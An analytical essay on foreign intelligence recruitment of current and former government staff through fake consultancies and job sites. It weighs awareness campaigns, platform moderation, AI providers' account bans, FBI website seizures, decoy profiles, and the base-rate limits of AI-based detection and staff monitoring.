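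Britain's Think Before You Link campaign gives similar advice and has an app that helps people judge suspicious profiles. Official counts of approaches can't show whether it works. In 2021 the government said more than 10,000 Britons had been approached, and FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026) cites the head of MI5 as putting the number at up to 20,000 in 2023. If these are running totals, they could only rise, and a campaign that taught people to report approaches would also raise the count.

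The Braunschweig phishing trial doesn't settle the question either, because every employee had regular training, so it can't show how many untrained people would have clicked. A defence ministry could brief a randomly chosen half of its staff, then test everyone with fake consulting offers and compare the two halves.

Warnings also have to reach people who have left government. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026), about 212,000 federal workers had left their jobs by late January 2026. They no longer have a security officer, and many are looking for work. Recruiters quickly exploited this. FDD (2025) found a Craigslist advertisement headed "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees", dated 6 February 2025, about two months before the NCSC notice. David Cattler, a former director of DCSA, told Nextgov/FCW that former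 senior officials are valuable because they keep their judgment and credibility after they leave the job.

### Reporting an approach

Clearance holders in the United States must report contact with anyone they know or suspect to be working for a foreign intelligence service. A fake recruiter who claims to run a consultancy in Colorado gives them little reason for suspicion, so the contact may go unreported.

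NCSC's advice on outside work avoids this weakness. It tells serving government employees to declare any outside job, including gig work, get permission first and have a security officer review the offer. The job itself triggers the check, and the employee knows about the job. A security officer reviewing a new geopolitical consulting client might ask questions that a sergeant pleased with the extra income would not. But someone who intends to sell secrets won't declare the job, and the advice doesn't cover people who have left government.

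The best evidence that awareness helps is the FBI's seizure of 13 fake consultancy sites in June 2026. Dan Wierzbicki of the FBI's Washington field office told the Associated Press that much of the information came from people who felt "something didn't seem right". Some had noticed that they were paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online payment system.

At least some of these people seem to have come forward after starting the work, and a few may have broken rules by then. If agencies punish everyone who took money, they lose some of their best informants. The Five Eyes bulletin mentions penalties that some recruits have faced, but it doesn't reassure people who have already written a report or two and want to stop.

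### Fake accounts and job advertisements

LinkedIn blocked or removed more than 121 million fake accounts in 2023 and left users to deal with 428,000, according to *Fake Accounts Are Getting Way More Common on LinkedIn*, a blog post by Besedo, which sells moderation services. LinkedIn therefore stopped more than 99.6 percent of the fakes it knew about before users had to deal with them. That percentage leaves out accounts that nobody recognised as fake, and a careful intelligence officer's persona would be one of those. LinkedIn's systems work best against people who register accounts in bulk, whereas an officer needs only a few and can build each one slowly.

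More recent figures cover only the European Union, where LinkedIn had 56.5 million active users in the first half of 2026. Social Media Today, a trade news site, reports that LinkedIn detected 46 percent more inauthentic activity there than in the previous six months. That category includes automated comments and groups of users who promote one another's posts, so the increase is weak evidence about espionage. It could also reflect more fakes, better detection or both.

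Fake recruiters would find it harder to get past identity checks than searches for suspicious accounts. LinkedIn lets members confirm their identity with an identity document or a work email address. Document checks stop recruiters from using invented identities, but the operators of the 13 seized sites also used the stolen identities of real people. A work address proves only that someone has an email account with that employer, so the owner of a sham firm could pass this check unless the platform also checked the firm.

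If LinkedIn acted alone, some fake recruiters would probably move to smaller platforms with fewer moderators. The operators of the 13 sites used at least five hiring platforms besides LinkedIn, according to the Justice Department. The U.S. Coast Guard told its staff that foreign officers search TikTok, Reddit and the Chinese app RedNote for potential sources.

The think tank FDD has proposed that the US government press LinkedIn and other recruitment sites to watch for suspicious activity, particularly advertisements seeking former officials with clearances. *DOGE Danger*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists this proposal alongside FDD's calls for congressional hearings and a report to Congress on foreign recruiting. A hearing request followed in January 2026, but it concerned North Korea's infiltration of American companies, according to the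 House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Requests Testimony from LinkedIn, Amazon, Palo Alto Networks* (2026).

Requiring job sites to check advertisements that mention security clearances might be more effective than general vigilance. Nextgov/FCW reports that one of the sham firms FDD found had advertised for an analyst with the "ability to obtain a U.S. security clearance". Clearances need a federal sponsor, so only an employer with classified government work has an honest reason to use that phrase. A job site could hold such an advertisement until the employer showed that it had a government contract. The checks would be inexpensive and would affect few honest companies.

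Fake recruiters would soon learn to leave the phrase out. Advertisements for people with "government experience" are common, and checking every employer who asks for it would take much more work. The rule would still slow fake recruiters down, because they would have to sort through more applicants who had never held a clearance.

### What AI companies can stop

An AI company can close accounts, train its models to refuse certain requests and publish what it learns about the people it bans. In the Nimbus Hub case, OpenAI closed accounts and published its findings. Training a model to refuse the requests would have been difficult, because an email inviting a policy analyst to a paid consultation is ordinary business. A model that declined to write such emails would also turn away thousands of real consultancies.

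OpenAI based its case on the whole pattern of the operators' requests, which a company can see only by examining a customer's activity over time. Such monitoring reduces the privacy of customers, most of whom have given no reason for suspicion.

Operators also expose themselves when they use AI tools to write internal reports. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in an influence campaign that used ChatGPT to polish work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection. The same accounts asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms. A disciplined intelligence service would keep its internal reports off a foreign company's computers, so AI companies probably catch careless operators much more often than careful ones.

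People banned from one AI service can still use others. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a probably Russian influence operation had returned after an earlier disruption, and that more and more of the operators it banned were using several AI models. In February 2026, it described a Russian user who had asked ChatGPT for prompts for Google's Gemini, then asked ChatGPT to alter an image that Gemini seemed to have made.

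Operators can also run a model on their own machines, as the Chinese harassment campaign did, and no company can then ban them from using it. Their messages might not be much worse, since the personalised emails in the Braunschweig trial came from small models run this way.

Publishing findings about fake recruiters may help more than banning their accounts, because other companies and possible targets can act on the findings. OpenAI began investigating one Russian account after a lead from Meta, which removed the Facebook pages that the account had been supplying. But publicity doesn't always stop the recruiting. FDD's researchers identified a Nimbus Hub website in November 2025 among more than 100 linked domains, and OpenAI named the firm in February 2026. According to FDD, people claiming to work for Nimbus Hub continued to seek sensitive information.

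One of the people they wrote to was the House committee staff member who received the $10,000 offer. The firm's original website had gone offline by the time OpenAI published. Its operators evidently thought the name could still be useful, or didn't know anyone had exposed it. Either way, they expected few targets to look it up.

### Seizing the websites

A court can let the FBI take over a website even when its owners are abroad and unidentified. Prosecutors alleged bribery, identity theft and money laundering as grounds for seizing the 13 sites. These grounds suited the evidence, because prosecutors could point to payments, false names and requests for inside information without having to show that a classified document had reached China. The FBI replaced the sites with notices explaining the seizures, which also warned any applicant who came back to check on an employer.

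Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney for the District of Columbia, said the scheme had been "stopped in its tracks", according to the Justice Department. But Wierzbicki told the Associated Press that the FBI believed there were other such sites.

On 30 June the China specialist Bill Hayton asked publicly whether a Singapore-based advisory firm that was approaching Western analysts was a front for Chinese intelligence, and it probably was. FDD examined the firm's website and found two near-copies, plus a fourth site with some of the same technical features. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) describes obvious fabrications on the fourth site. It listed the registration number of an unrelated London charity, telephone numbers that regulators reserve for film and television, and "recent" publications dated months in the future.

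FDD concluded that Beijing was probably continuing "unabated", but acknowledged that nothing concretely tied the four sites to Chinese intelligence. The operators registered the domains in March, May and June 2026, so at least some of the sites existed before the seizure on 10 June. These dates support the weaker conclusion that the FBI hadn't found every suspicious site, but they don't show that anyone rebuilt what it had seized.

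A Russian propaganda campaign known as Doppelganger, which copied the websites of real news organisations, provides better evidence of rebuilding. American authorities seized some of its domains in 2024, and FDD reports that the operators had replacements running within 24 hours. A fake consultancy would recover more slowly, because a job applicant may look into the firm, while a copied news page needs only readers who follow a link. The Five Eyes agencies list a limited history among the signs of a false employer, and operators who rebuild after a seizure have to start with a company that has none.

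AI makes it quicker to rebuild these sites. All four sites that FDD found were made with Lovable, an AI website builder, so Lovable could also notice when one customer creates sites for several unrelated consultancies. The use of the same builder weakens part of FDD's evidence, since sites made with it may look alike for innocent reasons. Matching registration dates and near-identical content are harder to explain that way.

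How much a seizure achieves depends on how early it comes. The affidavit lists seven recruits over about 31 months. If all 13 sites had run for that whole time, the operators would have needed about 58 months of running a site for each known recruit:

13 × 31 ÷ 7 ≈ 58.

The true figure is lower, because the sites probably didn't all open in November 2023 and investigators may not know of every recruit. But a site that lasted only a month or two would rarely recruit anybody. It therefore looks more useful for officials to combine tips from analysts and journalists with technical searches for related sites, as FDD suggests, than to make occasional large seizures. In Hayton's case, one public question led to four sites within about ten days.

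Prosecutors mostly reach the recruits, because the recruiters stay abroad. Nextgov/FCW counted at least five US cases announced in 2025 against current or former government personnel accused of passing information to foreign services, compared with one or two in each of the three previous years. Nearly all five began with online contact. Government Executive (2025) reports that one State Department official was sentenced to 48 months for sending classified documents to Chinese agents after dealing with two people who claimed to work for consulting firms. The increase could mean more spying or more effort by prosecutors. Either way, someone weighing an easy offer would find the chance of arrest harder to dismiss.

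### Decoys

Counterintelligence officers can also reply to the recruiters. FDD recommended that the government create "sock puppet" profiles, false identities designed to attract foreign services and reveal how they work. The House committee did something similar with a real person, FDD reports. After its staff member reported the $10,000 offer, it authorised him to keep talking to the supposed consultant so it could learn about the method. A real person has the advantage of a career the recruiters can check.

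Decoys also make a recruiter's apparent successes less trustworthy. Let s be the share of a recruiter's prospects who are decoys, v the share of real prospects who become sources, and w the share of decoys who keep up the pretence long enough to look like sources. The share of apparent sources who are genuine is then

(1 − s)v ÷ [(1 − s)v + sw].

Suppose 2 percent of real prospects would become sources and 5 percent of all prospects are decoys. If every decoy goes on to pose as a source, only about 28 percent of the recruiter's apparent sources are genuine. If only a quarter of the decoys do, about 60 percent are genuine. A few decoys have such a large effect because nearly all real prospects drop out, while decoys have no reason to.

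Advertising for recruits makes an intelligence service more vulnerable to decoys, because counterintelligence officers can send in a decoy's CV instead of waiting for a recruiter to find the decoy. According to the Five Eyes account, recruiters rank CVs by likely access, so an invented applicant with an ideal career would be near the top. If officers added 20 decoys to 400 real applications and the recruiter pursued the best 40, half of those conversations could be with counterintelligence.

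Maintaining a decoy takes a lot of work, because the recruiter eventually asks for a document and somebody has to approve something plausible but harmless. The FBI did this for four years with China's Ministry of State Security, which Ed Peng worked for, using what appeared to be one source. AI could write the messages for hundreds of decoys, but officials would still have to decide which real information to give away. A simpler approach would end each conversation before the recruiter asks for a document, which would still waste the recruiter's time and reveal which accounts send the money.

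The proposal also conflicts with platforms' efforts to remove fake accounts. TechRepublic's *Chinese Spies Using LinkedIn, Job Sites to Recruit Western Workers* (2026) reports that LinkedIn said after the Five Eyes bulletin that false accounts and misrepresented identities break its rules. A government that pressed LinkedIn to remove false profiles while creating its own would need the company either to agree or not to know. Honest employers would also waste some time on candidates who don't exist. Using serving staff who volunteer, as the committee's staff member in effect did, would avoid both problems, though there would be fewer volunteers than invented candidates.

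### Using AI to spot approaches

Language models could also flag suspicious job offers by checking what each offer asks for and who is behind it. Checking for AI-written text would work less well, because honest recruiters also use AI and some operators already hide their use of it. OpenAI found influence operators removing the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT and asking for prose in the style of a human journalist.

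False offers are rare among real ones, so even a good detector would mostly flag honest employers. Suppose, for illustration, that one offer in 10,000 comes from a foreign service, and that a model flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. Only about one flagged offer in 112 would then be false. The calculation is easier to extend in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often false offers show the sign ÷ how often honest ones do).

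Here the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and the model's flag multiplies them by 90. If a separate check finds something a hundred times as common among false employers as among real ones, such as a new website almost identical to another firm's, the odds rise to about 0.9 to 1, or nearly an even chance. The second multiplication is valid only if the two signs are independent. The increase is a reason to examine the company as well as read the message.

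Some offers would remain hard to classify. In 2025, a military officer from the United Arab Emirates went through official channels to meet staff leaving a US Defense Department technology unit and offered to hire all of them, roughly 30 people, according to ASIS International. The journalist Kim Zetter reported that none of those she spoke to planned to accept. Almost any detector would flag a foreign government offering good money to people with defence experience, but this officer made the offer openly.

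A tool that people choose to use would work better than one that scans everyone's messages. Clearance holders would probably submit only offers that already seemed odd. If one in twenty of those offers came from a foreign service, the same model's warnings would be right about 83 percent of the time. Privacy is also less of a problem, because the person decides what to share. A mistaken warning would lose an honest employer only one reply. Such a tool would help people like those the FBI interviewed, who sensed that something was wrong. It would have done little to stop Korbein Schultz, who kept selling even though he suspected that his client was linked to the Chinese government.

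To find people like Schultz, an employer would have to watch its staff, which is much harder to justify. In the invented example used earlier, ten of 4 million clearance holders begin spying each year. A system that flagged nine of those ten and 1% of everyone else would put about 40,000 loyal people under suspicion. For even one in ten of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one person in 50,000. Vendors would struggle to demonstrate such a rate because there are too few known spies to test a system on.

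Clearance holders have already agreed to continuous checks of their credit reports and court files. Supporters of monitoring can cite that agreement, and can add that an alarm need only prompt a closer look. But a program that read private messages would go further, because it would also read messages from friends and relatives who had not agreed to it. Staff who expected it might stop writing about debts or low spirits, and so hide troubles that an employer could help with. NCSC's notice advises employers to offer easy access to financial and mental health support, and a soldier who thought software was reading his messages would be less likely to seek that support.

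Monitoring what people do with protected documents on official systems is easier to defend, because it leaves their private lives alone and focuses on the harmful act. Its weakness is that many jobs involve reading widely. An intelligence analyst like Schultz who opens documents about rocket launchers and Taiwan may only be doing the job. A supply sergeant who opens them is easier to notice, so monitoring would probably work best on the lower-ranking staff whom recruiters can target when recruitment is cheap.
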